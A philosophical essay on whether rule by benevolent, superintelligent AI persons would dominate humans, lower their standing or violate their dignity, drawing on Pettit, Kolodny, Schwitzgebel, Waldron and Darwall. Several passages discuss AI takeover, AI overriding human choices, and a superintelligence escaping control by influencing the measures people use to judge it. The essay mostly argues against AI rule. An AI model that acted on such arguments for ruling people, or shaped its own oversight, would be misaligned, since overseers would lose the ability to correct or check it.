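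His two futures support this more modest conclusion. The aliens humanity would kill have a far stronger complaint than the humans the AI would restrain, so the AI should step in. But the humans may still have a complaint about living under it. Firefighters act rightly when they knock down a wall to stop a blaze from spreading, and the owner may still be entitled to have her wall rebuilt.

A republican can also deny that stopping the attack takes away any freedom worth having. If we count the aliens, a liberty to destroy other civilisations is not one that everybody could exercise at once, so it is not a basic liberty. People do lose their security in everything else, because an AI that can stop a war at its own discretion can also stop Marta's essay. The example would justify a guardian whose only power was to prevent atrocities. But the base case also puts AI systems in charge of taxes,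 courts and hospitals, and Luck would need a separate argument for each.

His example does show a risk in republicans' insistence that the people hold the final check on power, since in his story the people are the danger. A republican has to accept that risk or allow at least one power that the people do not control.

The comparison with parents offers less help to Marta's rulers. According to the encyclopedia, Pettit has accepted that without a state, all parents would dominate their children, whether they were kind or not. Where there is a state, laws against abuse make it dangerous for parents to misuse their power, and children eventually grow out of that power. No higher authority constrains Marta's rulers, and she will have no more control over them at seventy than she had at seven. By Gheaus's standard, they would have to show that any less dominating arrangement would fail to look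 after her adequately. If AI systems could provide the same care under human control, AI rule would not meet that standard.

Luck also cites a 1997 passage in which Pettit, after describing the institutions of a good republic, worried that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain it. Luck admits that the remark may be just rhetorical, but he thinks it may also show that Pettit's intuitions conflict with Sparrow's. The remark is weak evidence of this, because Pettit was discussing a republic in which citizens can contest what officials do. Incorruptible machines might make excellent officials in such a republic, but they would still be masters if they ruled and no one could remove them.

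### Could anyone control such a ruler?

A defender of AI rule might object that no government meets the republican standard. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that a government will dominate its citizens unless they are powerful enough to resist it, but that citizens with that much power can also dominate any individual among them. If so, Marta would have a master under any system, and she might reasonably prefer a benevolent AI to her fellow citizens.

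Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reject Simpson's argument, and Pettit has since restated their answer. In his view, the people are more like a team with a few fixed plans than a company that can adopt any plan it likes. They know how to vote a government out and contest its decisions, but they have no shared plan for persecuting one person. Similarly, drivers who all follow the rules of the road can avoid collisions together, but this doesn't enable them to organise an attack on cyclists. The reply is convincing for a stable democracy, although a people used to acting together might learn new plans. It doesn't apply to Marta's rulers, who can make new plans whenever they like.

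Domination can also be defined so broadly that it becomes too common to be worth complaining about. If the mere ability to overpower someone were enough, a very strong but gentle neighbour would dominate Marta. But he would risk arrest if he attacked her, like Gädeke's mugger in a well-policed park, and Marta has no such protection against her rulers.

The more serious difficulty is that people might be unable to control a superintelligence even if it let them try. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers an arrangement much milder than the base case. A superintelligent AI has authority over a limited field, such as monitoring treaty compliance, and human institutions run everything else. These institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and they must renew its mandate periodically.

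Rost argues that the AI would dominate people anyway. Independent central banks are acceptable partly because legislators understand enough about inflation to judge a bank's performance and can change its mandate. When an institution dominates people, republicans normally recommend reforming it, for instance by narrowing its powers or replacing its officials. But if the domination comes from the gap in ability between the AI and everyone else, reform "loses its target". A legal power to switch off the AI is not enough if nobody can use it in practice or tell when they should.

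So giving Marta a vote might not free her. But a gap in ability does not by itself create a master. A chess program can beat every human player without having any power over them. People can also sometimes control what they don't understand, as when a patient dismisses a surgeon whose operations keep going wrong. Rost accepts that we can judge some experts by their record, but points out that a superintelligence could influence the measures people used to judge it. That is a good reason to doubt that people could control an AI with broad powers, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could control one that did a narrow job with results anyone could see.

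Rost also mentions having several AIs check one another. This would limit each AI, and the limits would matter on Pettit's view because they would be external. But the AIs together would still have power over Marta that no human could check, just as a slave with three quarrelling owners is still a slave. Rost concludes that domination by a permanently superior mind needs new theory, because republicans developed their idea of control for people of roughly similar abilities. An objector might suspect that any theory built on democratic assumptions was bound to condemn such a ruler. Rost replies that the same framework yields mixed verdicts on existing bodies such as central banks. This shows that some unelected experts can meet its standards, but not that a superintelligence could.

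### Lost freedom and lost standing

The republican complaint is that Marta has lost her freedom, whereas Kolodny's is that others rank above her. Pettit thinks the two complaints differ in three ways, although slavery gives rise to both.

They have different sources. Domination always involves a power to interfere, whereas caste and unequal regard can subordinate someone without it.

Domination and subordination also differ in whether anyone has to notice them. A woman may learn years later that her employer could have ruined her at any time, and realise that she was less free than she thought. Subordination, as Pettit reads Kolodny, cannot go unnoticed like this, because the parties must register the greater power by using it, welcoming it or submitting to it.

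Finally, domination clearly wrongs a person when it makes her basic liberties insecure, whereas subordination clearly wrongs her when it is untempered.

Pettit's example of domination without subordination comes from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Suppose Torvald is well meaning, regrets this power and never uses it, and Nora neither fears him nor feels grateful. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, she is no longer subordinate to him. But he could still take control of her money tomorrow, so she is not free, and only a change in the law or culture would free her. Kolodny could reply that a law favouring all husbands ranks Nora below men in general, however Torvald behaves. The example would avoid this reply if a clerical error had given the power to Torvald alone.

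AI persons who ruled Marta would differ from this Torvald because they would use their power every day. They would both dominate her and rank above her. A ruler without conscious experience fits the example better. If it counts as an agent, it dominates her, but it cannot be her superior because she could never have been its equal.

Kindness therefore affects the two complaints differently. Pettit notes that Kolodny's conditions on officials, such as using power only for impersonal reasons, might be either rules that others enforce or ideals that officials choose to follow. If choosing to follow them is enough, AI persons could do much to repair Marta's standing by governing with restraint, but this would not restore her freedom, because she would depend on their continued restraint.

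Pettit also thinks that, on Kolodny's account, the weaker party can end her subordination by refusing to submit. He finds this awkward because it lets us blame people for their own low position. But Kolodny's account doesn't seem to have this implication. If using power over someone is enough to subordinate her, as Pettit himself reports, then Marta's defiance wouldn't end her subordination while her rulers went on governing her.

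Humans could be subordinate to AI persons without being dominated by them. Suppose humans govern themselves under a constitution that reliably stops AI persons from interfering in anyone's basic liberties. Marta can vote and publish what she likes, but shopkeepers stop serving her when an AI person enters. Editors print AI persons' letters and ignore hers, and her neighbours abandon their plans for the town square as soon as an AI person objects. The AI persons enjoy this treatment, and Marta has learned to step aside. None of them has the power to interfere with her, so she passes the eyeball test, yet she clearly ranks below them. A republican could warn that such customs might eventually make her liberties insecure. Kolodny can object to the customs as they are, unless the AI persons merit this extra regard as greater beings.

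## Would equal standing still be owed if AIs were greater beings than humans?

Relational egalitarians usually argue that people should be social equals because they are moral equals. Bengtson (2024), in *Unjust equal relations*, finds this argument in Anderson, in Kolodny's earlier work and in the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, who objects to status hierarchies because they treat people who matter equally as if they did not. The argument works well against kings, but most people think humans have a higher moral status than dogs. If AI persons had a higher moral status than humans, the argument would give Marta no objection to ranking below them and might even support their rule.

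Only rulers with moral status of their own could use this challenge, which probably excludes a system without experience, however clever it is.

### How a being could matter more than a human

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways a being might have more moral status than humans. Philosophers often say that humans have "full" moral status, which suggests that no being could have more.

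An AI might be greater than humans by having more of something that already matters. Classical utilitarians base moral status on the capacity for pleasure and pain, and Schwitzgebel's *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a hypothetical AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human. Others base status on rationality, or on the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play, and an AI might surpass us in those too. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked about digital minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Some respondents questioned whether that figure was meaningful. Their doubt is reasonable, because we can tell that one toothache is worse than another, but it is hard to say what would make one life's joys a thousand times greater than another's.

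A being might instead have a capacity that humans lack and cannot imagine. Schwitzgebel compares us with sea turtles, which can perhaps feel pleasure and pain but cannot consider ethical norms. If the ability to consider ethical norms raises us above turtles, some further ability might raise another being above us. Anyone who thinks that moral status depends on a single capacity can reject this argument, but someone who thinks it depends on several has no clear reason to assume that humans have them all. Still, such a capacity would be a poor basis for demanding obedience, because Marta could no more check a ruler's claim to a capacity she cannot conceive of than commoners could check aristocrats' claim to a special quality of blood.

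The remaining possibility is that a single AI might count as more than one person. It might split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and there may be no right answer to whether it is one person, a hundred or some number in between. Schwitzgebel thinks we might give such a being more weight than one human for some purposes. But this doesn't obviously place anyone above Marta, since a hundred strangers in a lifeboat may together have a stronger claim to rescue than she does without any of them outranking her.

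### Why more ability might not mean more status

Humans differ in how much joy they feel and how well they reason, but we do not normally think that cheerful or clever people matter more. Schwitzgebel suggests that full moral status may have a threshold, and that how far someone is above it makes no difference. If so, a superhuman AI would have the same moral status as a human.

He sees two possible answers to this reply. The AI might have so much more of the relevant capacity that the difference becomes one of kind. Or it might have the same formal status as a human but deserve more weight in practice. Some utilitarians, for example, grant humans and mice the same standing in principle but favour humans because they think human experience is richer.

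The threshold is also hard to justify. Arneson (1999) argues that belonging to the human species cannot be what makes humans moral equals. If we met aliens who looked like green slime but behaved in complex ways, we could not refuse them respect merely because they weren't human. So equality seems to need some capacity as its basis, but people have every plausible capacity to different degrees. If the capacity to reason gives someone moral status, it is unclear why a greater capacity does not give them a higher status, a problem philosophers call the variations objection.

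Bengtson quotes a later version of the problem, which Arneson presents as a dilemma. If the basis of equality comes in degrees, moral status should come in degrees too. If the basis is all or nothing, it will be too trivial to justify treating people as equals. For example, a person either can or can't form a plan, but it would be odd if everything we owed her depended on an ability as minor as planning lunch.

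Rawls's answer was that equality rests on a range property, which a being has completely if some underlying capacity falls within a certain range. He compared it to being inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre than others, but every point inside the circle is equally inside it. If *c*(*x*) is how much of the capacity a being *x* has, and *t* is the threshold, then

*R*(*x*) = 1 if *c*(*x*) ≥ *t*, and *R*(*x*) = 0 otherwise.

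Suppose *t* is 10, Marta has 40, her neighbour has 55 and an AI person has 4,000. Then *R* is 1 for all three, so they are equals. For Rawls, the underlying capacity was the ability to form and pursue a conception of a good life and to have a sense of justice.

The formula does not explain why differences above 10 should stop mattering. *R* could just as easily have a threshold of 1,000, which would exclude every human. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* sets out the related problem that any threshold seems arbitrary to those just below it. A being that scores 9.9 is almost exactly like one that scores 10. Solving either problem requires a reason to use this threshold and ignore the rest of the scale.

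### Declining to measure people

Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, finds such a reason in what it means to respect someone. He argues that we should treat persons as "opaque", attending only to their outward features as agents. On this view, if a woman can evidently run her own life, we should not assess how well her mind works before deciding what standing to give her. At a polling station, the clerk checks her name and hands her a ballot. If he first asked her to solve a puzzle, he would insult her even if she solved it.

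Carter calls this opacity respect. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (Carter, 2021), he says that we can have moral reasons to attend only to the range property without denying the differences in ability beneath it. He also thinks that societies construct a person's moral or political status, and that they should base it on the range property alone.

An AI might be able to judge Marta's intelligence, self-control and political sense from an hour's conversation, and might be unable to avoid doing so, just as a fluent reader cannot look at a road sign without reading it. Such an AI could still show opacity respect if, as Carter's view seems to imply, this requires only leaving these judgments out when it decides what standing Marta should have, rather than being ignorant of her abilities. People already do something like this. A teacher who knows that her colleague failed his exams at school can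 ignore the fact when the staff elect a chair, though it may still affect her tone of voice. An AI might do this better than the teacher if its designers could stop its estimates from influencing certain decisions.

Whether it should do so is harder to say. A defender of AI rule could point out that parents assess what their children can handle, and that the AI is as far above Marta as she is above a toddler. But parents assess a toddler because she cannot yet run her own life, not because they are cleverer than she is. Two brilliant scientists with a daughter of average intelligence have to stop assessing her this way when she grows up, even if they are still far cleverer than she is. If the reason for opacity is what the person being assessed can do, it applies however able the observer is. This also helps with the alternative threshold of 1,000. An AI person who passes it may have remarkable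 powers, but Marta can still do everything that made it disrespectful to measure her.

Opacity respect cannot forbid all measurement, because we want governments to test drivers and surgeons. Carter considers a similar objection, that his view would rule out many of the assessments people make of one another every day. *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (Carter, 2019) distinguishes two versions of the view. In the first, only the state owes citizens opacity respect. In the second, individuals owe it to each other regarding their basic capacities as agents, and the state also owes it regarding some non-basic capacities. The state owes opacity respect in both versions, so AI rulers would owe it in the base case, where they run the state.

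If political judgment is one of the capacities that a state may not measure, Marta's rulers cannot deny her a vote on the grounds that her judgment is worse than theirs. They could still argue that their government gets better results, since comparing two systems of government does not require measuring anyone's judgment. But that argument is about how well public power serves the public, and it would be just as strong if the rulers had no higher moral status than Marta.

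The same idea limits what the rulers may do with their knowledge. Bennett's *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect* uses Carter's idea to argue that forcing offenders to undergo treatments that alter their brains is disrespectful. Rulers who could read Marta's mind well enough to adjust it would have to refrain, even if the adjustment would make her calmer.

Andrea Sangiovanni's case against hierarchy avoids the objection that people vary in the capacities said to give them equal worth, because it does not depend on any such capacity. He thinks treating someone as an inferior is wrong when it attacks her sense of who she is, and a greater being could do this to a human as easily as another human could. However, rulers who treated people courteously might not attack their sense of self at all, so this approach protects people more clearly from contempt than from being ruled.

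### How moral unequals should live together

If the threshold reply fails and AI persons have a higher moral status than humans, relational egalitarians must explain how beings of unequal moral status should relate to one another. Most of them have not done so.

Bengtson describes two views. On the broad view, justice requires all beings with moral status to relate as equals, whether or not they are moral equals. On the narrow view, moral equals should relate as equals and moral unequals as unequals. The narrow view implies that Marta's rulers in the base case would create an injustice if they were greater beings and gave humans an equal share of power.

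*Relational egalitarianism and moral unequals* (Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen 2023) explores the broad view, and Bengtson's later paper draws on it for an argument in that view's favour. If equal relationships are valuable in themselves, as some relational egalitarians think, it seems natural that an equal relationship between moral unequals should also have value, though perhaps less. But Bengtson points out that an equal relationship between moral equals might be valuable either because it is equal or because it accurately reflects how much each party matters. An equal relationship between Marta and a greater being would have this value only if equality is what counts, and even then the value would be impersonal, so it would give Marta no complaint of her own.

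The broad view also seems to go too far, because it implies that a two-year-old should have as much say as her parents about when she goes to bed. One could answer that the relationship should be as equal as the child's interests allow, which isn't very equal when she is two. Bengtson therefore turns to an adult and a dog, where the narrow view implies that equal power would be unjust even if it were better for the dog. He allows that some readers will find this implausible and reject the narrow view. He mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that social relations between moral unequals are neither good nor bad. His earlier paper *Animals and Relational Egalitarianism(s)* (Bengtson, 2022) argues that a relation can be "non-unequal" as well as equal or unequal, so two parties who are not equals need not be superior and inferior.

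Philosophers have asked whether humans can owe relational equality to animals, a case in which humans hold the higher position. In *Relational equality and the status of animals*, Magaña and Cass identify three obstacles: animals cannot treat us as equals in return, they seem to lack a sense of self-worth that inferior treatment could damage, and many people deny that animals are our moral equals. Only the third could count against Marta, because she can treat AI persons as equals and understands perfectly well where she stands.

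Magaña and Cass think that all three obstacles rest on a mistaken idea of what relational equality demands. Some hierarchies between humans and animals may therefore be objectionable, as Magaña (2025) says in a summary of their argument. People have worshipped some animals as gods and exterminated others as plagues, and Australia once treated emus as a wartime enemy. If having a lower moral status does not make every such position acceptable for an emu, it would not make every position acceptable for Marta. But this does not show that she would be owed a share in government, because someone can object to treating emus as enemies without thinking that emus should vote.

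We probably deny animals the vote because they cannot follow a debate about taxes or accept that they have lost an election, rather than because they have a lower moral status than humans. *Artificial Persons* (2026) observes that our reason for excluding chimpanzees is not that we think they are less sentient than us. If lower status were the reason, then perhaps humans should not vote in a society that includes greater beings. But suppose a dog could follow the debate and accept the result. We might still rescue a child before him in a fire, yet it would be unfair to deny him a vote because he was a lesser being. It would be unfair to deny humans a vote for the same reason if they lived alongside greater AIs.

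### From ability to status, priority and rule

A person who thinks greater beings should rule us may be making three inferences. The first is that AI persons have a higher moral status because they have greater abilities. The second is that, because they have a higher status, their interests come first when they conflict with ours. The third is that they have a right to rule because their interests come first.

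Even without a threshold, greater ability would give an AI higher moral status only if it were the kind of ability that gives a being moral status. According to Bengtson, Arneson's most plausible candidate is rational agency, which includes weighing reasons, making choices and carrying out long-term plans. An AI might predict the weather or design a bridge far better than any human without being more of an agent in this sense. It might also be a better agent, but then the question would again be whether differences in agency matter once a being has enough of it.

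It is more plausible that higher moral status would give AIs priority over humans. We would save a baby before a dog in a house fire, and Schwitzgebel asks whether we should accept that a rescuer ought to save superhuman AIs before us. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that agents with superhuman moral status could have a legitimate dominant claim on scarce resources, even at humanity's expense.

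A being can have priority without having higher status. *Futures with Digital Minds* says that AIs with an enormous capacity for welfare might have stronger claims to resources because they could gain much more welfare from them. Similarly, a hospital that gives its last bed to the patient who will benefit most does not imply that she matters more than the others. Higher status also does not give priority in every conflict. For example, most people who would save a baby before a dog would not torture the dog to cure the baby's cold.

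The weakest inference is that beings whose interests deserve priority should also rule. Rescuers may save babies first without letting them direct the rescue. Likewise, an AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than a human might deserve a great deal of electricity but know nothing about criminal law. How much a being's interests should count in a decision is a separate question from who should make it. A human government could give an AI person's interests ten times the weight of a human's and still make the decisions itself.

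Getting from priority to rule requires another appeal to ability, namely that AI persons should rule because they would do it well. But that argument doesn't depend on their moral status, so it would also support rule by a system without experience if it governed better. Nor does greater ability by itself give anyone a right to rule, just as a nutritionist who knows better than Marta what she should eat isn't entitled to lock her fridge.

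On the narrow view, unequal moral status leads directly to unequal social standing. Power is part of social standing, and Bengtson accepts, for the sake of argument, Kolodny's claim that political power is an especially important part. He concludes that if two parties ought to relate as unequals, justice sometimes gives us a reason to grant one of them less political power. His main example is a criminal and a victim, but the reasoning would also apply to humans and greater AIs.

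Bengtson stresses that other reasons can outweigh this one. More importantly for Marta, having less power is different from having none. Bengtson raises the possibility that moral unequals should relate as unequals only to the extent that they are unequal. If an AI person mattered twice as much as a human, this might justify giving it two votes to the human's one. In the base case humans have no votes that count, which would be proportionate only if they hardly mattered in comparison. A government that protected Marta's health and safety so carefully could not easily claim that she mattered so little.

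### The AI's complaint against human rule

If AI persons are above the threshold for moral equality, then humans also owe them equal standing. Imagine that humans rule over AI persons and treat them generously. They supply all the computing power the AI persons want, never delete one without its consent, and listen politely to their views on public affairs. But no AI person can ever vote or hold office. An AI person in this society could make the same complaint against humans that Marta makes against her rulers.

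There may be nobody to make this complaint yet. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as largely hypothetical for now, and says current AI systems could have moral status only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. *Artificial Persons*, by contrast, argues that contemporary systems seem capable of being reasonable and rational in Rawls's sense, and that this matters more for their status than whether they share some faint subjectivity with shrimp. It holds that sentience calls for consideration, whereas personhood calls for respect. If that is right, an AI might have a claim to equal standing even if it felt very little. But a system that has learned from human writing might seem reasonable whether or not it was, so seeming reasonable is weaker evidence in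 an AI than in a human stranger.

Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss a clearer case in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. In a story set in 2080, a company builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Because AI systems caused catastrophes in the 2030s, the company confines and watches her, secretly places her in virtual situations to test her behaviour, and modifies her goals. Bradley and Saad argue that such treatment could deeply wrong a being that merits moral consideration. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, though they do not recommend creating wholly unaligned ones instead.

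Emma's worst grievances are about mistreatment. If the company never deceived her or tampered with her mind, but she still had to live under human governments that neither she nor any later AI person could influence, her remaining complaint would be about her standing, like Marta's.

Parents make their children, but their authority ends when the children grow up, so having made AI persons does not seem enough to entitle humans to rule them. Another possible justification is that we could design AI persons to enjoy serving us. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) reports that Steve Petersen thinks it permissible to create AI systems trained to be willing servants, and that Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree. If Petersen is right, AI rulers might use the same permission to design human embryos that would grow up happy to be ruled, and then claim that this generation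 had no complaint.

Safety is a better reason for human control. A reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's essay argues that we could destroy superior AIs that threatened us, just as we kill threatening wolves. A being's higher status does not seem to cancel our right to defend ourselves. But self-defence justifies controlling someone only while they are dangerous, so it could support human rule over AI persons only until people had good reason to trust them. AI persons who feared humans could make the same argument for ruling us.

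If neither side may rule the other permanently, they could govern together, with one vote for each person. But Bradley and Saad note that people could mass-produce systems like Emma soon after creating the first, because copying one takes far less computing power than developing it. If there were a hundred AI persons for every human, Marta would have as much influence as any one of them, but humans could lose every vote on which the two groups disagreed. An AI person might also copy itself a thousand times the night before an election, and officials would have to decide whether it was entitled to a thousand ballots. Reserving half the seats in parliament for humans would protect Marta, but her vote would then count for more than an AI person's, and the AI persons could object that she ranked above them.

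## Does subordination to AI violate human dignity?

People who cannot say which abilities give a being its moral status may still feel sure that AI rule would violate human dignity. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that writers contradict themselves about dignity, saying that slavery is wrong because it takes away people's dignity but also that nothing anyone does to a person, including enslaving her, can take it away.

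The contradiction disappears if we distinguish two meanings of "dignity", a worth that no one can lose and a rank that a person can lose. AI rulers could take away Marta's dignity if it is a rank, but if it is a worth, they could only fail to honour it. Rank is the older meaning in English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word had no settled use for the unearned worth of all persons until about 1830 to 1850.

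### A worth above any price

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of dignity as worth in 1785. He wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. If a thing has a price, we can replace it with something equivalent, but a being with dignity has no equivalent. If a fire destroyed a chair in Marta's workshop, an insurer could pay for another just as good. If the fire killed Marta, finding another furniture restorer would not make up for her death. Kant thought humans have this worth because they are capable of morality, and Marta would be capable of it under any government.

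Rulers who honoured this worth would not trade one person's life for other people's benefit. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. It held that deliberately killing the passengers would violate their dignity even if they were about to die anyway. AI rulers could be just as strict, and nothing in the base case suggests that they treat people as replaceable.

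Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, points out that we protect and treasure what has worth, but respect and defer to a person of high rank. Marta's rulers could treasure her as a curator treasures a vase, without consulting her, so if dignity is only a worth, her complaint is weak.

Elizabeth Anderson brings worth and rank closer together. Waldron reports that she reads Kant as extending an aristocratic idea of honour to everyone. A man of honour treats his independence as above price, so he will not exchange it for any material advantage. On this reading, someone who defends AI rule by pointing out that Marta's life scores 90 instead of 60 wrongly puts a price on her independence. But people give up some independence for money whenever they take a job, and most of them keep their dignity. We still need to know which kind of independence is above price, and the idea of dignity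 as rank gives a more definite answer.

### High rank for everyone

Waldron thinks that when modern societies adopted human rights, they gave everybody high rank rather than abolishing it. He borrows from the philosopher Gregory Vlastos, who compared us to a caste society with a single, very high caste. For example, chivalry once protected captured knights, while common soldiers could expect abuse or slaughter. The Geneva Conventions now forbid degrading treatment of any prisoner. Mordacci's *A Short History and Theory of Respect* describes a similar change in the idea of respect, which was hierarchical until Enlightenment thinkers, particularly Kant, made it egalitarian.

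Marta keeps much of this high rank. Waldron argues that ordinary legal practice respects people's dignity. Lawmakers publish rules and rely on people to apply the rules to themselves, instead of driving them like cows with a prod. Courts hear a person's side before they decide her case, which nobody does for a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. Litigants can argue about what the law means, and lawyers speak for those who would argue badly. AI courts could do all of this and give every defendant an excellent advocate.

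But noblemen also insisted on being consulted in great affairs of state. Waldron sees the vote as the same privilege, now held by tens of millions of people, and thinks it still matters even though each vote counts for so little. The American judge Learned Hand knew that his vote determined nothing, but he said that under "a bevy of Platonic guardians" he would miss having some part, at least in theory, in public affairs, and Marta does not have even a theoretical part.

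It also matters that Marta is excluded for being human. Waldron distinguishes condition status, which depends on circumstances anyone might fall into, such as childhood or bankruptcy, from sortal status, which depends on what sort of person someone is, as it did under slavery and apartheid. Children grow up and bankrupts may recover, but Marta will always be human. Waldron holds only that there are no different sorts of *human* person, so his principle does not directly rule out a law that ranks AI persons above humans. Still, such a law would make being human a lifelong disadvantage, as being born a serf once was.

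A defender of AI rule might answer that people can have a high rank without a share in government. In a case from 1606, officers arrested the Countess of Rutland over a debt, and the court of Star Chamber ruled that nobody could arrest a countess for debt. The judges considered her a peer of the realm even though she could not sit in Parliament. Perhaps all humans under AI rule would be like the countess. However, she had only part of a peer's rank. An earl had the same protection from arrest and also a seat in Parliament, which she was denied because she was a woman.

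### Must the rank be the highest?

The political theorist George Kateb holds that human dignity depends on humanity's being the greatest type of being on earth, though he adds "so far". If he is right, human dignity would end as soon as a greater being arrived, even if that being never had any contact with people. That is hard to believe, because the being would have done nothing to anyone. People who accepted the traditional great chain of being, which Waldron discusses, ranked humans above animals but below angels and God, and they still thought that humans had a special dignity.

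Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, considers men in a misogynistic society who feel degraded when asked to cook or clean. The request does not affect their human dignity, because they lose only a privilege over women. Humans who felt degraded merely because AI persons had become their equals would be making the same mistake.

In the base case, humans have the same rank as one another, since none of them has a say, and perhaps dignity requires only that. But Waldron thinks the rank must be high as well as equal. He compares it to the position of someone who can demand a hearing, and says it is more like giving commands than obeying them. In public matters, Marta only obeys commands, while citizens of a democracy also give them.

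So human dignity requires a rank high enough to include a voice in public affairs, but not the highest rank. An angel who stayed in heaven could outrank Marta without affecting her dignity, but one who set her taxes and gave her no say would take away some of it.

Waldron describes a rank that modern societies have given people, but it does not follow that AI rulers owe them that rank. He mentions Hannah Arendt's view that Athenian citizens treated one another as equals because this made a certain kind of political community possible, not because they believed they were equal by nature. If human dignity has the same basis, it does not matter that AIs are cleverer than we are. But the history of dignity gives an AI ruler no reason to want to belong to such a community.

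### Sharing the rank with machines

If people could extend the rank of nobles to commoners, they might also extend it to AIs. People have often justified exploitation and violence by denying their victims full personhood. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) warn that extending personhood to nonhumans could also harm humans, by diluting their unique status. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical reasons, and they propose splitting the bundle up for AIs. Courts can already arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach, and they could similarly hold an ownerless AI liable without giving it a vote.

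Dilution by itself is not a convincing worry. When commoners gained the rank of nobles, the rank became less exclusive but, on Waldron's view, stayed high. Leibo and colleagues are more persuasive when they describe particular ways people might lose standing. Because of deepfakes, people might have to scan their bodies to vote, sign a document or hold a secure conversation, until passing the scan mattered more than being a good artist or a trustworthy friend. Poor people might sell their credentials to wealthy AIs, and others might then doubt that any poor person was who she claimed to be. Someone might let an AI assistant keep his diary, then write his emails and finally suggest his goals, until he only approved its plans. These futures are imagined, and most could happen even if nobody treated AIs as persons, just as a bank's software can lock out a customer without being a person.

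Splitting up the bundle may be more dangerous for Marta. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AIs could have "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that courts could punish them but they could not vote. Marta is already in that position. If personhood is whatever bundle a community finds it useful to confer, and AI rulers decide what is useful, they can remove the vote from the human bundle without being wrong about any fact about her. She can say they are mistaken only if she has a worth that nobody conferred on her, such as the one Kant described.

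### Weighing interests and answering for decisions

Most philosophers who write about dignity think it demands respect. Stephen Darwall's "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977) explained how we can owe everyone equal respect and still respect some people more than others. Appraisal respect is a high opinion of someone's character or conduct. To adapt an example from Leibo and colleagues, a skilled tennis player can lose it by breaking the sport's code of conduct. Recognition respect is giving proper weight to some fact about someone, such as her being a person, when deciding what to do. Marta's rulers might have a low opinion of her political judgment and still owe her recognition respect.

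Darwall later came to think that persons also have the authority to make demands on one another and to hold one another to account. A ruler that gave every human interest exactly the weight it deserved might therefore still fail to give Marta this respect. Suppose a driver parks his van across the door of her workshop. He recognises her authority only if he moves it because she is entitled to tell him to, rather than because blocked doors are inefficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwall credits this idea to Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century lawyer. Pufendorf observed that the last argument against an insulting man is usually "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself".

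Marta's rulers could weigh her interests perfectly and still be accountable to no one. They might give full weight to her wish to stay in her workshop, then demolish it to make room for a railway. Her objection would show them how much she minded, but it would not be a demand they had to meet. Are they failing to respect her, or does she only lack power?

Perhaps Marta only lacks power. A traveller robbed on an island without police still has every right to demand her money back, though nobody will enforce it. Two people can also respect each other fully even if one could easily overpower the other. AI persons could accept that Marta was entitled to hold them to account, listen to her complaint, explain themselves, and compensate her when she was right.

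But Marta's rulers would also be the only judges of whether she was right. A company director is not really accountable to his shareholders if he alone decides whether his answers are good enough. If nobody could change the difference in power, it would not show disrespect. But if AI persons could give humans a way to overrule them and chose not to, they would give little weight to an authority they claimed to recognise. They might have a good reason, such as a serious risk that people would use that power to do terrible harm. Without such a reason, keeping all the power would itself be disrespectful.

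Being accountable to someone doesn't always mean giving them a vote. The driver has to answer to Marta for blocking her door, but he doesn't have to let her vote on where he works. The same would be true of AI persons who merely lived alongside humans. Rulers, however, make demands on Marta and punish her if she disobeys, so they already treat her as someone who can answer for what she does. On Darwall's view, people who make demands on each other implicitly grant each other the same basic standing. It would be odd to put Marta on trial as a responsible adult and then treat her objections to the law as mere information, not as claims that deserve an answer. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, also draws political conclusions from Darwall's later theory, arguing that political engagement is valuable partly because agency is, and that more people should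 accept the republican ideal of not being vulnerable to others' power.

A system without experience cannot respect or disrespect Marta, so any disrespect would come from the people who put it in charge.

### Humiliation and servility

In *The Decent Society* (1996), the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. Institutions humiliate someone when they give her a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured. They can do this by taking away her control over important parts of her life. Marta controls her work and her marriage but not the law, so whether AI rule humiliates her depends partly on how important control over the law is.

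By Margalit's definition, Marta can have a sound reason to feel humiliated without feeling it. Daniel Statman, in *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect*, argues that accounts of humiliation based on human dignity are too detached from psychological reality, and proposes a subjective account instead. If humiliation depends on how people feel, nobody has humiliated Marta as long as she is cheerful. But an English court held in 2005 that treatment can degrade a patient who is unaware of it, and this seems right. The same seems true of an old woman whose carer talks to her as if she were a toddler.

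Etinson has a different worry about Margalit's definition. He imagines that someone steals the custom-built bicycle that Sheila, who is disabled, needs to get around, and does it to leave her helpless. This is humiliating treatment, but it seems wrong to say that she has a reason to feel humiliated, since only the thief should be ashamed. Etinson prefers to say that she has permission to feel humiliated, meaning the feeling would not be a mistake. This fits Marta's situation well. She can restore chairs all day without thinking about her position, and a neighbour who finds the same position unbearable is not being oversensitive.

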